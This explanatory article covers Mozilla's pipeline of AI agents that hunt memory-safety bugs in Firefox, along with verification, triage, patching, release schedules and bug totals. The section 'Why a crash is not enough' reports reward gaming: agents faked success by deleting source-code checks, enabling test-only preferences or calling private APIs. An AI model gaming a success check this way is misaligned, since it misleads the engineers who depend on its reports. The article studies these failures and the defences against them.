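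Checking with AddressSanitizer can confirm a bug, but it can't show that a file is free of them. If the tool reports that Firefox used memory it had already released, then Firefox did so, even if the agent has misunderstood the cause. If the tool reports nothing, the bug may not exist, or the agent may have written a page that doesn't trigger it.

Mozilla's published tools for this kind of work define what counts as a crash. According to PyPI's *fx-audit-mcp*, the browser test ignores crashes that match a list of known patterns, such as common hangs during Firefox shutdown. The JavaScript engine test checks for an abrupt exit, or for an error from AddressSanitizer or a related tool that catches other operations with unpredictable results. Ordinary JavaScript errors, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, don't count, because an engine that reports them is working properly.

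A written report is much weaker evidence, because a language model can describe an imaginary bug as fluently as a real one. Its reports of real bugs also contain mistakes. In a May Hacker News thread titled *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a Mozilla developer who works on the JavaScript engine and posts as sfink wrote that the AI's analysis of a problem is "usually subtly wrong in important ways". An engineer who had only the text might reject a real bug because the explanation was wrong.

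IainIreland, another developer of the JavaScript engine, described a false alarm from Claude Opus. After fixing a bug, the developer asked Opus to look for similar problems elsewhere in the code. It initially reported one, but when asked for a test case, it worked for 20 minutes and gave up.

Because this check takes little effort, an AI agent can try far-fetched ideas. Most of the wrong ones end with a page that doesn't crash Firefox, so no engineer has to read about them. A static analysis tool that sfink maintains has to be more cautious. It looks for one risky pattern in Firefox's source code without running it, and developers must deal with every warning before they can add a patch to Firefox. Too many false warnings would lead them to ignore the tool, so sfink made it less sensitive and accepted that it would miss some bugs.

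Claude began to report real vulnerabilities in one of the cases that sfink had left out of the tool as unlikely to matter. sfink hurried to add the case, but by the time the improved tool had scanned all of Firefox, Claude had already found every important problem on the tool's list. The list also included several other problems, and sfink still doesn't know whether anything could trigger them in practice.

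Engineers don't always have a test case when they fix a security bug. In HieronymusBosch's thread, the user mccr8, who writes as a Mozilla developer, said they sometimes have only a record of where the browser crashed or a vague warning from static analysis. With a test case, they can run the same page before and after a fix and compare the results.

### Why a crash is not enough

AddressSanitizer shows that one copy of Firefox misused memory under one set of conditions, but not that a website could create those conditions on a user's computer. Mozilla tells the agent in its prompt that a bug exists, and the harness counts a crash as success, so agents sometimes caused a crash by changing the browser.

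Grinstead told Vo that in some runs the agent altered Firefox's source code to create the flaw it then reported. For example, a function might check that a list has at least five entries before it reads the fifth. If the agent deletes that check, it can make the function read past the end of a shorter list. AddressSanitizer will correctly report an out-of-bounds access, but the bug exists only in the agent's altered copy of Firefox.

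In other runs, the agent switched on settings meant for developers. Some of Firefox's internal settings, called preferences, exist only for automated tests. A web page can't change these, so a crash that requires changing one doesn't endanger ordinary users.

Grinstead gave Help Net Security another example, the use of a private API. An API is a set of functions that one piece of software makes available to another. Firefox has public APIs for web pages and private ones for its own code and tests. A private function may skip certain checks because only trusted code is supposed to call it, so an agent that calls it from a test can crash the browser in a way that no website could.

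Grinstead said that in most of the false positives, the agent had changed "some precondition in order to trigger an issue that would otherwise be valid". In these cases the code may contain a real mistake, but nothing can reach it in normal use.

Not every change to the browser makes a report false. For example, agents may modify the content process when they test for sandbox escapes, since an attacker could do the same. AddressSanitizer can't distinguish such a change from cheating because it checks only how the program uses memory.

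### The verifier

Mozilla relies on the verifier to tell real flaws from false alarms. According to ChatPRD's *Create an AI-Powered Patch and Verification Loop for Security Bugs*, every suspected bug goes through the verifier before another agent tries to write a fix. Vo reports that the verifier looks for changes to the source code, unrealistic settings and invalid assumptions, and that it greatly reduces the false positives that reach engineers.

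Suppose an agent testing for a sandbox escape makes the content process request an icon that doesn't exist, but also removes the parent process's check on such requests. The verifier should accept the first change and reject the report because of the second.

Using a separate agent to verify the result probably helps. The first agent may have tried a dozen times to make Firefox crash, assuming there was a bug. The verifier's task is to find out what is wrong with the result.

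But the verifier is also a language model and can misjudge a case. Some false reports reached Mozilla's engineers, who recognised them. Grinstead said that whenever this happened, the team updated the harness to prevent similar problems. Mozilla hasn't described the individual updates. If a report relied on a testing preference, for example, the team could tell the agents not to use that preference or program the harness to reject any test that does. Rejecting the tests would be more reliable, because an agent might ignore an instruction. Either update would address a kind of cheating the team has already seen, and a new model may find others.

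### Fewer than 15 false positives

Grinstead told Help Net Security in May 2026 that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. If engineers received those 271 reports and at most 14 false ones, no more than about 5 percent of the reports were false. The false positives seem to be separate from the 271, because sfink's understanding was that none of the 271 had turned out to be false.

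This is very low compared with reports that outsiders send to open-source projects. At curl, about 85 percent of reports in the spring didn't lead to a confirmed vulnerability, even after their quality had improved. The comparison somewhat favors Mozilla, because its figure includes only reports that its own system has already filtered, while curl's includes everything outsiders submit.

The 5 percent is an estimate, because Mozilla hasn't published the number of reports that reached its engineers. Grinstead's total may cover the whole project, including bugs that other models found and bugs that Mozilla fixed in other releases. In that case, there were more valid reports and the share of false ones was lower. For instance, with 400 valid reports, 14 false ones would be 3.4 percent of all reports. Several agents may also have reported the same bug, and it's unclear how Mozilla would count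 those reports.

The estimate also doesn't measure how much the system filtered out. sfink vaguely remembered an early figure for Claude's raw findings in the "mid-thousands". If it was 5,000, only about one in 18 ended up among the 271. But the others weren't all false alarms. Some may have been duplicates or ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and the raw figure may include findings from Opus as well as Mythos Preview.

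Some of the suspected bugs that the system discarded may have been real security bugs. An agent can run out of attempts before it triggers a bug, and the verifier can reject a valid test by mistake. Mozilla hasn't estimated how often either happens. A stricter verifier would reduce false positives, but the system would probably also miss more real bugs.

### Flaws that cause no memory error

Grinstead called the system "extremely reliable" at filtering out false positives, as long as it has a clearly defined condition for success. AddressSanitizer supplies that condition for memory errors. But a browser can have security flaws that involve no memory error, such as exposing one website's data to another or giving a site access to the camera without asking the user.

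mccr8 wrote in HieronymusBosch's thread that the method is "only as good as your validator", meaning whatever decides that a test has succeeded. In mccr8's view, the results lean towards memory corruption because those bugs pass the check most easily. Another user, mozdeco, who writes as a member of the team, stated that the harness "only looks for crashes".

A reader called tialaramex examined some of the public bug reports and noticed that all of them involved C++ code, which the reader estimated at about a quarter of Firefox. A search for memory errors should mostly find bugs in C++, since Rust's compiler prevents most such errors and Mozilla's ranking favours C++ files. We can infer little from this about how many security bugs remain in the rest of the browser, because logic mistakes in Rust or JavaScript code normally wouldn't trigger AddressSanitizer.

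Firefox's JavaScript engine also makes heavy use of assertions, automatic checks that can expose a mistake before the program misuses any memory. sfink guessed that many of the bugs were found this way, while mozdeco wrote that almost all of Mythos Preview's bugs showed evidence of memory corruption. Both may be right, because according to sfink, the models try to build a proof of concept even after an assertion has failed.

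Neither kind of check would catch bug 2023817, the wallpaper flaw, because nothing fails when the parent process decodes a harmless image into pixels. An attacker would also need a flaw in the image decoder, and Mozilla describes that second flaw as "hypothetical" in its summary.

Whether this counts as a security bug depends on how much the parent process should trust an image from a content process. If the decoders are sound, the parent can safely accept any image. But image formats are complicated, and a decoder bug is much more serious in the parent, which has no sandbox.

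Mozilla's developers had already dealt with a similar question in *Bug 1985987*, an older Bugzilla entry about a plan to fetch and decode images in a content process. In the first draft, that process converted each image to PNG before sending it to the parent. A developer noted that PNG is still a complex format and that "we shouldn't trust the data coming from the child" (the content process). The developer wanted to replace PNG with a simple format close to raw pixels, which would leave the parent much less to interpret and an attacker fewer mistakes to exploit.

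The wallpaper bug violates this principle. According to Mozilla's summary, finding it involved "difficult-to-automate reasoning about the trust-level of inputs in the parent process".

It's unclear how a system that looks only for crashes found such a bug, but mozdeco's comments offer a possible answer. mozdeco said that a small number of bugs came from "manual auditing" and had no test case, though "easily more than 90%" of the total had one. If the total is the 271, fewer than 28 bugs lacked a test case. mozdeco also mentioned a handful of bugs that showed no signs of memory corruption, in JavaScript code that handles messages between processes, and said that one of them was in Mozilla's post. That is probably the wallpaper bug. "Manual auditing" could mean that people read the code themselves or directed a model to, but either way somebody had to judge the finding without a crash.

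mccr8 suggested a way to bring more of these flaws within reach of an automatic check. Developers could add a JavaScript function to the test version of Firefox that crashes only when the parent process runs it. An agent that caused this particular crash would have proved that it could run its own scripts in the parent, even if no memory error had occurred.

A similar check for the wallpaper bug might crash the test browser whenever the parent decodes an image from a content process. The developers would first have to decide that the parent should never do this. If there is sometimes a good reason for it, the check would produce false alarms until they added exceptions. They would also need a separate check for each kind of flaw, and could write checks only for the kinds they had thought of. mccr8 wondered whether people would have to keep writing these checks, or whether models would get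 better at identifying dangerous conditions and ways to test for them on their own.

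## How does a confirmed finding become a fix that reaches users?

Once a finding passes the verifier, Mozilla handles it much like any other Firefox security bug. The 20-year-old XSLT flaw is a useful example because Mozilla has published its bug number (2025977), cause and severity.

### Removing duplicates

Mozilla first compares each finding with the bugs it already knows about, before tracking, triage and the work of shipping a fix.

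Duplicates can be hard to recognise. The XSLT flaw occurs when one lookup in a table triggers another, and two agents could write very different pages that cause this. Two separate mistakes can also make Firefox crash in the same function. Mozilla hasn't published its method for telling these cases apart. Treating two bugs as one is worse than treating one bug as two, since engineers might fix the first and close both reports. The test cases offer some protection, because after fixing one bug, an engineer can run the page from the other report to see whether Firefox still crashes.

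Outside researchers also send duplicates, and as of March 2026 these had recently increased, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). Some researchers had found bugs before Mozilla's internal tools did. Mozilla now reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a bug, longer than before, and acknowledges that this may affect more outside reports. It also now requires a simple, reproducible test case for any reward, so outside researchers must meet much the same standard as Mozilla's agents.

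### Filing and triage

A new finding goes into Bugzilla as a restricted report. According to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, outsiders can see only the report's number, not its title or the names of the people working on it.

Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle* describes the triage. Somebody checks that the bug is reproducible, assigns it to the right component of Firefox and gives that component's developers access to the report, since few people can see security bugs by default. Whoever does the triage also rates the bug's severity, and asks a senior engineer or a senior member of the security team if they can't choose a rating.

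Bugs without a test case often get stuck at this point. Some crash reports from users' computers show memory corruption that looks exploitable, but the crash happened so long after the original error that nobody can trace the cause. Mozilla marks these bugs as "stalled" and eventually closes many of them without a fix. The pipeline's findings mostly avoid this problem because an engineer can reproduce the crash.

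Severe bugs get the highest priority, which means Mozilla wants the fix in the current release. The engineer responsible should comment within three days with a rough estimate of when a patch will be ready. Mozilla aims to fix sec-critical bugs within two weeks and sec-high bugs within six. Outside researchers often publish their findings after 60 days, and testing and release use up part of that time. Mozilla hasn't said how often it met these targets in the spring.

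### The four severity ratings

Mozilla defines the ratings by what an attacker could do and what the user would have to do first:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| sec-critical | Technically the same as sec-high, but users are in immediate danger | A flaw that attackers already exploit, or one that is exceptionally easy to exploit |
| sec-high | An attacker could compromise many users who are only browsing normally | Most memory errors, sandbox escapes, theft of files from the user's computer |
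| sec-moderate | The attack needs unusual steps from the user, has a limited effect, or only helps with a further attack | Revealing the user's name on the operating system |
| sec-low | The bug affects security, but the effect is very limited or attackers usually can't exploit it | Revealing that the user has visited a particular site |

The XSLT flaw is a use-after-free that an attacker could exploit just by getting somebody to open a web page. It is rated sec-high, as were about two-thirds of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150.

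Some conditions lower a bug's rating. If an attack works only when the user has opened Firefox's developer tools, for example, the bug can be rated sec-moderate at most. A race condition is a bug that causes harm only if two operations overlap in the wrong way. If it is unreliable, the same limit applies unless the attacker can keep retrying.

The test case can also help engineers judge how severe a bug is. Two of the twelve bugs that Mozilla described in May involve race conditions. According to Mozilla, the test for one exploits the race "reliably", and the test for the other sends Firefox thousands of certificate hashes to prolong the vulnerable moment. An engineer who saw only an occasional crash might have rated either bug less severe.

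The May post gives a "safe crash", in which the program stops before anything worse can happen, as an example of a sec-low bug. The official definitions are narrower. A bug that lets a web page force the user to restart the whole browser can be sec-low, but a safe crash of one content process isn't a security bug.

### Is an unexploited bug a vulnerability?

Some readers of the May post objected because none of these ratings requires a successful attack. They consider a bug a vulnerability only once somebody has shown that an attacker can use it. AddressSanitizer can prove that the XSLT code uses memory after releasing it. To exploit this, an attacker would still have to get data of their choosing into that memory at the right moment, then use the result to take control of the process. Either step might be impossible.

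Mozilla acknowledges that a sec-high bug is not necessarily exploitable in practice, but it generally doesn't build exploits to check. It rates a bug sec-high if AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access.

Mozilla doesn't limit its fixes to bugs it can exploit, partly because a failed attempt is weak evidence that a bug is safe. Opus 4.6 produced only two working attacks on the bugs Anthropic had reported, but a better model or a patient expert might succeed with the others. Fixing only the bugs it could exploit itself would leave users exposed to more skilled attackers.

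The other reason is that proving a bug is exploitable takes time. Mozilla would have to fix an exploitable bug anyway, so a week spent on the proof mostly delays the repair. Fixing a bug that turns out to be harmless wastes some work and carries a small risk of breaking something else.

Mozilla makes exceptions where it knows a defence works. For example, Firefox overwrites the memory of certain deleted layout objects with a special pattern, so that any later use of them should cause only a crash. Mozilla doesn't count those crashes as security bugs, even though Firefox is using memory it has already released.

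Part of the dispute is about vocabulary, because Mozilla calls even sec-low bugs vulnerabilities. That approach makes sense for deciding what to fix, and Mozilla has long treated memory errors found by fuzzing the same way. But the critics are right that the ratings don't measure how many attacks Mozilla prevented. Nobody knows how many of the sec-high bugs an attacker could actually have exploited.

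### Who writes the fix?

In May, Grinstead said that for every bug in Mozilla's post, one engineer had written the patch and another had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. "We have not found it to be automatable," Grinstead added. The team asked AI for a patch for each bug but usually couldn't use the code directly, so engineers used it as a guide for writing their own.

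In June, Grinstead described a more automated process to Vo:

1. A patching agent receives the verified finding and proposes a fix.
2. The harness applies the patch and rebuilds Firefox.
3. It runs the original test page again to see whether the crash has gone.
4. The patch enters Mozilla's normal review, where engineers decide whether it is good enough.

In both accounts, AI drafted patches and a person had the final say. Lenny's Newsletter also lists, among the topics of the June interview, why AI-generated patches still can't ship on their own. The accounts differ mainly in that TechCrunch describes an engineer writing a new patch with the draft as a guide, while Vo describes the draft itself going to review. Mozilla may have changed its practice in between, or Vo's summary may leave out the rewriting. Grinstead's May statement also covered a particular set of bugs, whereas the June one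 described the system in general. Mozilla hasn't published how many drafts pass review unchanged.

The automatic retest shows only that one page no longer crashes Firefox. If the agent fixed the XSLT flaw by making one function look up its table entry again after the nested lookup, the test page would work, but another function that keeps a pointer into the same table could still fail. A patch might also stop the crash by disabling something that websites need. ChatPRD therefore recommends running variations of the original test and the tests for the surrounding code before accepting a fix.

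Grinstead gave Vo an example of what an engineer adds. The agent had written a correct fix for the bug it was given, a place where Firefox failed to validate something properly. An experienced engineer recognised the same problem in several related places and expanded the patch into a broader design change.

Once Mozilla's engineers know the cause of any security bug, they must look for similar mistakes elsewhere, according to the Mozilla page on the life cycle. They should ask whether one person misunderstood something, whether a function is too easy to misuse, or whether the code was correct until somebody changed another part of Firefox. The answer may lead to an automatic check that catches similar mistakes before they enter the code.

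### The people involved

If one person wrote the fix and another reviewed it for each of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, that would make 542 assignments. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla says others built the pipeline, triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed the releases. They worked long days for several months.

Mozilla had already pulled teams together in this way to handle the reports that Anthropic sent in February. Grinstead described that effort to Axios in March as "sort of an incident response". In an incident response, which usually follows a break-in or a serious outage, people from different teams put aside their planned work and someone coordinates them until the emergency is over. Mozilla was responding to more bugs than its usual process could handle, not to a known attack.

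The engineers who fixed the bugs also gave feedback to the pipeline's builders, for example when a false report got past the verifier. Better reports saved the engineers time, but Mozilla could add machines to the search far more easily than it could add people who know the XSLT code.

### Publishing a patch without revealing the flaw

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a patch as soon as a developer adds it to the main copy, which Mozilla calls landing it. Users don't get the fix until the next release, and in the meantime an attacker can read the patch and work out what was wrong.

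Developers therefore try not to draw attention to a security patch. According to Mozilla, the note that accompanies it shouldn't contain words such as "security", "overflow" or "use-after-free", or even name the person who approved the patch. Developers should also test these patches on their own computers where possible, because anyone can view what they send to Mozilla's shared test servers. If they must use the servers, they can combine the patch with unrelated work or present it as something else, such as a performance improvement.

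AI has made this kind of disguise less effective. An older version of Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* gave its purpose as "don't 0-day ourselves". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix is available, and Mozilla worried that people watching its code would recognise an obvious security patch. The current version says that AI tools can analyse most such patches on their own, find the underlying flaw and how to trigger it, and often develop a proof of concept. Mozilla now relies mainly on shipping fixes as quickly as possible.

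Mozilla has relaxed its rules accordingly. Most sec-high patches used to need the security team's approval before landing. Now a developer needs that approval only if the bug is in the parent process and a content process can trigger it. Even those patches are exempt if the bug is recent and has never reached users outside the Nightly test version. A fix for a flaw like the XSLT one, which affects the process that handles the page, can land without the security team's approval.

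For a sandbox escape, the developer must explain how easily someone could work out the flaw from the patch, which older versions have the flaw and how likely the patch is to break something. The security team can let the patch land immediately, hold back its tests or delay it until just before a release. The team most often tells the developer to land it whenever they like.

Developers used to keep the tests for a security fix out of the public code until users had updated. Mozilla now thinks this precaution is often not worth the effort. It still advises developers to hold tests back for at least four weeks after the release if the flaw is unusually hard to trigger or to deduce from the patch. The `<legend>` bug, which the agent took fourteen tries to reproduce, would probably qualify.

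Neither page gives a date for these changes, so Mozilla may have handled some of the spring's fixes under the older rules.

### Testing and release

After the patch lands, Mozilla gives its testers access to the restricted report so they can check the fix. It wants someone other than the patch's author to check it, because the author may have built a mistaken assumption into both the patch and its test. Mozilla also notes that it announces security fixes publicly, so a fix that doesn't work leaves users worse off than before.

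The fix may have to go into several versions of Firefox. New code passes through two test versions, Nightly and Beta, before it reaches the ordinary release. Mozilla also maintains Extended Support Release (ESR) versions for roughly a year each, mainly with security fixes. A flaw as old as the XSLT one could be in all of these versions. Sec-critical and sec-high bugs are automatic candidates for backporting, which means adapting a patch to an older version. Backporting needs particular care because the patch may rely on changes that the older version lacks.

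Mozilla shipped the Mythos Preview fixes in Firefox 150 and the dot releases (minor updates) around it. Any bug that was in a released version then needs a CVE and an entry in a public security advisory. Bugs that existed only in Nightly or Beta don't need an advisory. In the spring, Mozilla put the bugs its own staff had found into rollups.

### Why Mozilla opened twelve reports early

The Bugzilla report normally stays restricted even after the advisory appears. It may contain a working test case and a discussion of what went wrong, which could help an attacker target anyone who hasn't updated. Mozilla usually opens the report after six months and a couple of releases.

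On 7 May, only 16 days after announcing the 271 fixes, Mozilla made twelve of the bug reports public. It called this a "calculated decision", given the public interest and the urgency for other software makers. Mozilla tried to cover different parts of the browser but described the selection as "somewhat arbitrary", so the twelve reports are useful as examples but not as a representative sample.

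Some users who hadn't updated faced a greater risk as a result. But the patches were already public, and if AI can work out a flaw from its patch, as Mozilla now believes, keeping a bug report private protects users less than it used to. It still makes an attacker do some work, and Mozilla evidently considers that useful, because in November it was still restricting access to reports of fixed bugs until most users had updated.

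### Changes by November 2026

Mozilla also began releasing fixes more often. In the spring it published a major version every four weeks, with one scheduled dot release in between. On 6 May, Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla would schedule a dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions, though release managers could skip a week if there was no good reason to publish. Some finished fixes had been waiting weeks to ship, and Mozilla was already making extra releases at unpredictable times.

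Firefox 152 had as many as six dot releases. Mozilla then moved to releasing a new major version every two weeks, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September. According to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), the aim was to get bug fixes and finished features to users sooner and make the schedule more predictable. TechSpot reported that Sylvestre Ledru, a director at Mozilla, called the faster schedule an "experiment" for the time being.

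The new schedule gives attackers less time to study a patch before users receive it, though this only helps users who install the updates. It also makes more work for the people who support Firefox. Support questions typically rise by about 30 percent in the ten days after a release. With releases two weeks apart, that leaves only a few quiet days in each cycle, and Mozilla warned that its volunteers might burn out.

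*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2 November 2026) reports that Mozilla has also stopped grouping internally found memory-safety bugs under shared CVEs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each one because the rules for assigning CVEs may change. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves.

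Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, uses the new format. One entry describes a use-after-free in the code for drawing text and includes its own CVE, a severity of "high" and a link to a Bugzilla report. It lists the reporter only as "Mozilla", which could mean a fuzzer, an engineer reading code or an AI agent.

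## What did the search find, and how do the published totals fit together?

Mozilla gave three totals for the spring, and each counts something different:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 271 | Bugs that Mythos Preview identified and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | Bugs in Firefox 150's three rollups, which Mozilla's own staff found by any method |
| 423 | All security bugs that Mozilla fixed in its April releases, whoever found them |

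### How severe were the 271 bugs?

When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs in April, it didn't say how serious they were. On 7 May, it reported that 180 were sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low, and that none were sec-critical.

In the two weeks between those posts, outsiders had little information beyond the official advisory. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that Firefox 150 fixed more than 40 CVEs, only three of which were credited to Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor or didn't qualify for a public CVE. They might, for example, be mistakes in code that no attacker could exploit.

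The later figures contradict most of this, since two-thirds of the bugs were sec-high. The three CVEs covered bugs from an earlier search by Anthropic, which Mozilla treated as outside reports and didn't count among the 271. Mozilla's staff found the 271 by running the model themselves, so Mozilla put them in the rollups, which are credited to employees and the fuzzing team with no mention of Claude.

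In the same advisory, Mozilla (2026) credits named outside reporters with 38 CVEs, including Anthropic's three, and rates nine high, 18 moderate and 11 low. Less than a quarter were high severity, compared with two-thirds of the 271. This rough comparison doesn't show that the model was better than people at finding dangerous flaws, because Mozilla's harness looks for memory errors, which Mozilla usually rates sec-high on their symptoms alone. Many of the outside reports concerned other problems, such as spoofing or ways around cookie protections.

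SecurityWeek was partly right. Of the 271 bugs, 91 were of moderate or low severity, and IainIreland wrote in HieronymusBosch's thread that the 271 were "absolutely not" all exploitable.

The advisory's wording caused another misunderstanding in that thread. Each rollup's description includes the words "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption", which a reader called ZrArm took to mean that most of them didn't. mozdeco replied that Mozilla had used the same sentence for years and that the wording had nothing to do with Mythos Preview.

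### Why do the rollups contain 316 bugs?

Mozilla sorted its internal findings in Firefox 150 into three rollups according to which supported versions needed the fix. Leaving out Thunderbird, the email program that shares much of Firefox's code, they look like this:

| Rollup | Bugs | Versions that received the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | Firefox 150 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | Firefox 150 and ESR 140.10 |
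| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | Firefox 150, ESR 140.10 and ESR 115.35 |

The second and third rollups contain 162 bugs that were also in ESR 140, an extended-support version, and 55 of these were in the older ESR 115 too. About half of the bugs had therefore been in Firefox for many releases. The other 154 aren't necessarily newer, because Mozilla doesn't always adapt fixes for less severe flaws to its older versions.

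The total of 316 is 45 more than the 271 because the rollups contain everything Mozilla's staff found for that release. Mozilla says its security team also uses fuzzing, manual inspection and the same pipeline with other models. If all 271 bugs are in the rollups, as Mozilla's explanation implies, those methods found the other 45.

### What made up April's 423 fixes?

The 423 fixes include the 271, another 41 for bugs that outsiders reported, and 111 for other bugs that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla says the 111 split "roughly in third" between three sources, which would be about 37 each:

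| Source | Fixes in April | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | Published |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 | Estimate |
| The pipeline with other models | About 37 | Estimate |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 | Estimate |
| Outside reports | 41 | Published |
| **All sources** | **423** | **Published** |

By this estimate, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs fixed in April, or 73 percent. The whole pipeline, including other models, found about 345, or 82 percent. Both figures are approximate because Mozilla gave only rough thirds. If each "third" were between 30 and 45 bugs, Mythos Preview's total would be 301 to 316, and the pipeline's would be 337 to 352.

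The advisories support the figure for outside reports. Firefox 150 has 38 CVEs credited to named reporters. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 149.0.2, published on 7 April, adds two, and Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 150.0.1, published on 28 April, adds one. The total is 41, which matches the published number. The match also suggests that Mozilla counted Anthropic's three bugs as outside reports, so they aren't part of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

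The remaining 382 fixes were for bugs that Mozilla found itself. Firefox 150's rollups account for 316 of them. Most of the other 66 probably shipped in the two smaller updates, since each has its own rollup. Mythos Preview would have found about another 37 bugs among those 66.

Mozilla also mentions Mythos Preview fixes in Firefox 150.0.2, but Mozilla's (2026) advisory for that update is dated 7 May, so they aren't part of the April total. Mythos Preview had therefore found more than the estimated 308 by the time Mozilla described the project.

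Mozilla published a severity breakdown only for the 271 fixes. The other 152 may have a different mix, and they apparently addressed at least one more serious bug, because Mozilla rated a rollup in Firefox 150.0.1 as critical.

### How unusual was April?

Mozilla's May post includes a bar chart of security fixes by month, covering all sources and all severities. Willison, in *117 posts tagged “mozilla”*, wrote out the values:

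| Period | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 258 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

In 2025 the monthly number of fixes ranged from 17 to 31 and averaged 21.5. April 2026 had nearly 20 times that average, slightly more than the 420 fixes of the previous 15 months combined.

The increase in fixes began before Mythos Preview. In February, Firefox 148 fixed 22 bugs that Anthropic had reported. Even without those, the month had 39 fixes, more than any month in 2025. Mozilla's own harness was probably too new to account for many of those 39.

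Sources other than the pipeline also contributed to April's increase. Without the pipeline's estimated 345 bugs, April would still have had about 78 fixes, more than three times the 2025 monthly average. The 41 outside reports alone outnumbered the fixes from all sources in any month of 2025.

IainIreland denied that the jump came from a looser definition of a security bug, writing that Mozilla had applied its normal standards. IainIreland argued that if those standards overstate the number of real vulnerabilities, they did so in the earlier months too. Mozilla did keep some ordinary bugs hidden because Mythos Preview was still secret, but IainIreland said these would have been labeled sec-other and left out of the count.

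The graph shows when fixes shipped, not when the bugs entered Firefox. Many of the bugs fixed in April were years old. Mozilla was working through a backlog of bugs that its earlier methods had missed, so the jump doesn't mean that Firefox suddenly became more dangerous.

It's difficult to extend the comparison beyond April using CVEs, because Mozilla has since dropped the rollups, as Braun and Kerschbaumer reported. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reported 77 fixes in a single October release. Firefox 150's advisory has only 43 entries, but three of them are rollups that contain 316 bugs. If each of the other 40 entries covers one bug, Firefox 150 fixed 356 bugs, more than Firefox 158 did.

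Firefox still had undiscovered vulnerabilities after April. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more in November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and Mozilla had begun to release updates by the time of the article.

### The twelve public reports

The twelve bug reports that Mozilla opened in May fall into four groups, though some could belong to more than one:

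| Kind | Reports | Parts of Firefox involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escapes | 5 | Stored website data, a network protocol called WebTransport, messages between processes, browser wallpaper, and a sandbox for outside libraries |
| Web page features | 5 | XSLT, tables, `<legend>`, `<object>` and the colour picker |
| JavaScript engine | 1 | WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs on web pages |
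| Network code | 1 | DNS lookups |

The easiest bug to follow involves HTML tables, where a web developer can make one cell cover several rows by setting its `rowspan`. A value of 0 makes the cell continue to the end of its section of the table. Firefox limits how many rows a cell may cover, but a page could exceed the limit by combining this value with more than 65,535 rows.

Firefox stored the number in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything larger than 65,535. Adding one more row at that limit typically resets such a field to zero. Code that relies on the number can then get the table's size wrong.

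The 20-year-old XSLT bug is a use-after-free, not an overflow, but it also survived for years in a feature that any web page can use.

One of the sandbox escapes began with a number, which Firefox's JavaScript engine stores in the same 64-bit format as references to objects. The standard for decimal numbers sets aside a huge range of bit patterns to mean "not a number" (NaN), for results such as zero divided by zero. Only one pattern is necessary, so the engine uses others to represent objects and their memory addresses.

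This saves space, but numbers that come from elsewhere need careful handling. A compromised content process could send the parent process a NaN whose bits looked like a reference to an object. The parent could then treat data controlled by the attacker as one of its own objects. mccr8, who accidentally introduced the flaw and later fixed it, recalled focusing on the more complicated parts of that code and missing the danger in a simple number.

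Another of the five concerns RLBox, which Firefox uses to isolate third-party libraries from the rest of the process they run in. Firefox has to check any value it copies out of this isolated area, and the bug was a gap in those checks. An attacker who used it would escape the library's isolation but could still be inside the separate sandbox around the content process.

The WebAssembly bug was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. To make programs run faster, Firefox translates them into machine code and leaves out steps that seem unnecessary. Because of a faulty comparison, it could leave out the step that fills in a new data structure, even when the program would later use that structure. The program might then treat whatever was already in that memory as a valid object. Mozilla judged that an attacker might be able to use this to read and change memory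 at will.

IainIreland, who fixed many of the JavaScript bugs, was most impressed by a type that programmers call "time of check to time of use". In these bugs, the program checks that something is safe, does other work, and then acts as if the check still held. A test case triggers the bug by changing the situation in between. For example, a function might confirm that a list has ten entries, run a script from the page that shortens it to two, and then read the tenth entry. IainIreland guessed that AI has an advantage over fuzzers here because it starts from the code and can look for ways to make one of the programmer's assumptions false.

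Mozilla chose the twelve reports somewhat arbitrarily, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of bug was. Five of the twelve were sandbox escapes, but the share among all the findings could be different.

Mozilla doesn't identify the model behind each report either. Opus 4.6 found some of the sandbox escapes in the wider project, and the bug numbers are weak evidence that it may have found some in the sample too. Bugzilla numbers reports in the order people file them, and the four lowest numbers among the twelve all belong to sandbox escapes, which Mozilla's first experiments with Opus 4.6 were looking for. But mccr8 attributed one of those four, the NaN bug, to Mythos Preview, so a low number isn't enough to establish that Opus 4.6 found a bug.

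### An escape route that stayed closed

Mozilla also examined what its agents had tried without success. The harness's logs contained many attempts to escape the sandbox through "prototype pollution", a technique that outside researchers had used against Firefox in recent years. An earlier change to the browser stopped these attempts.

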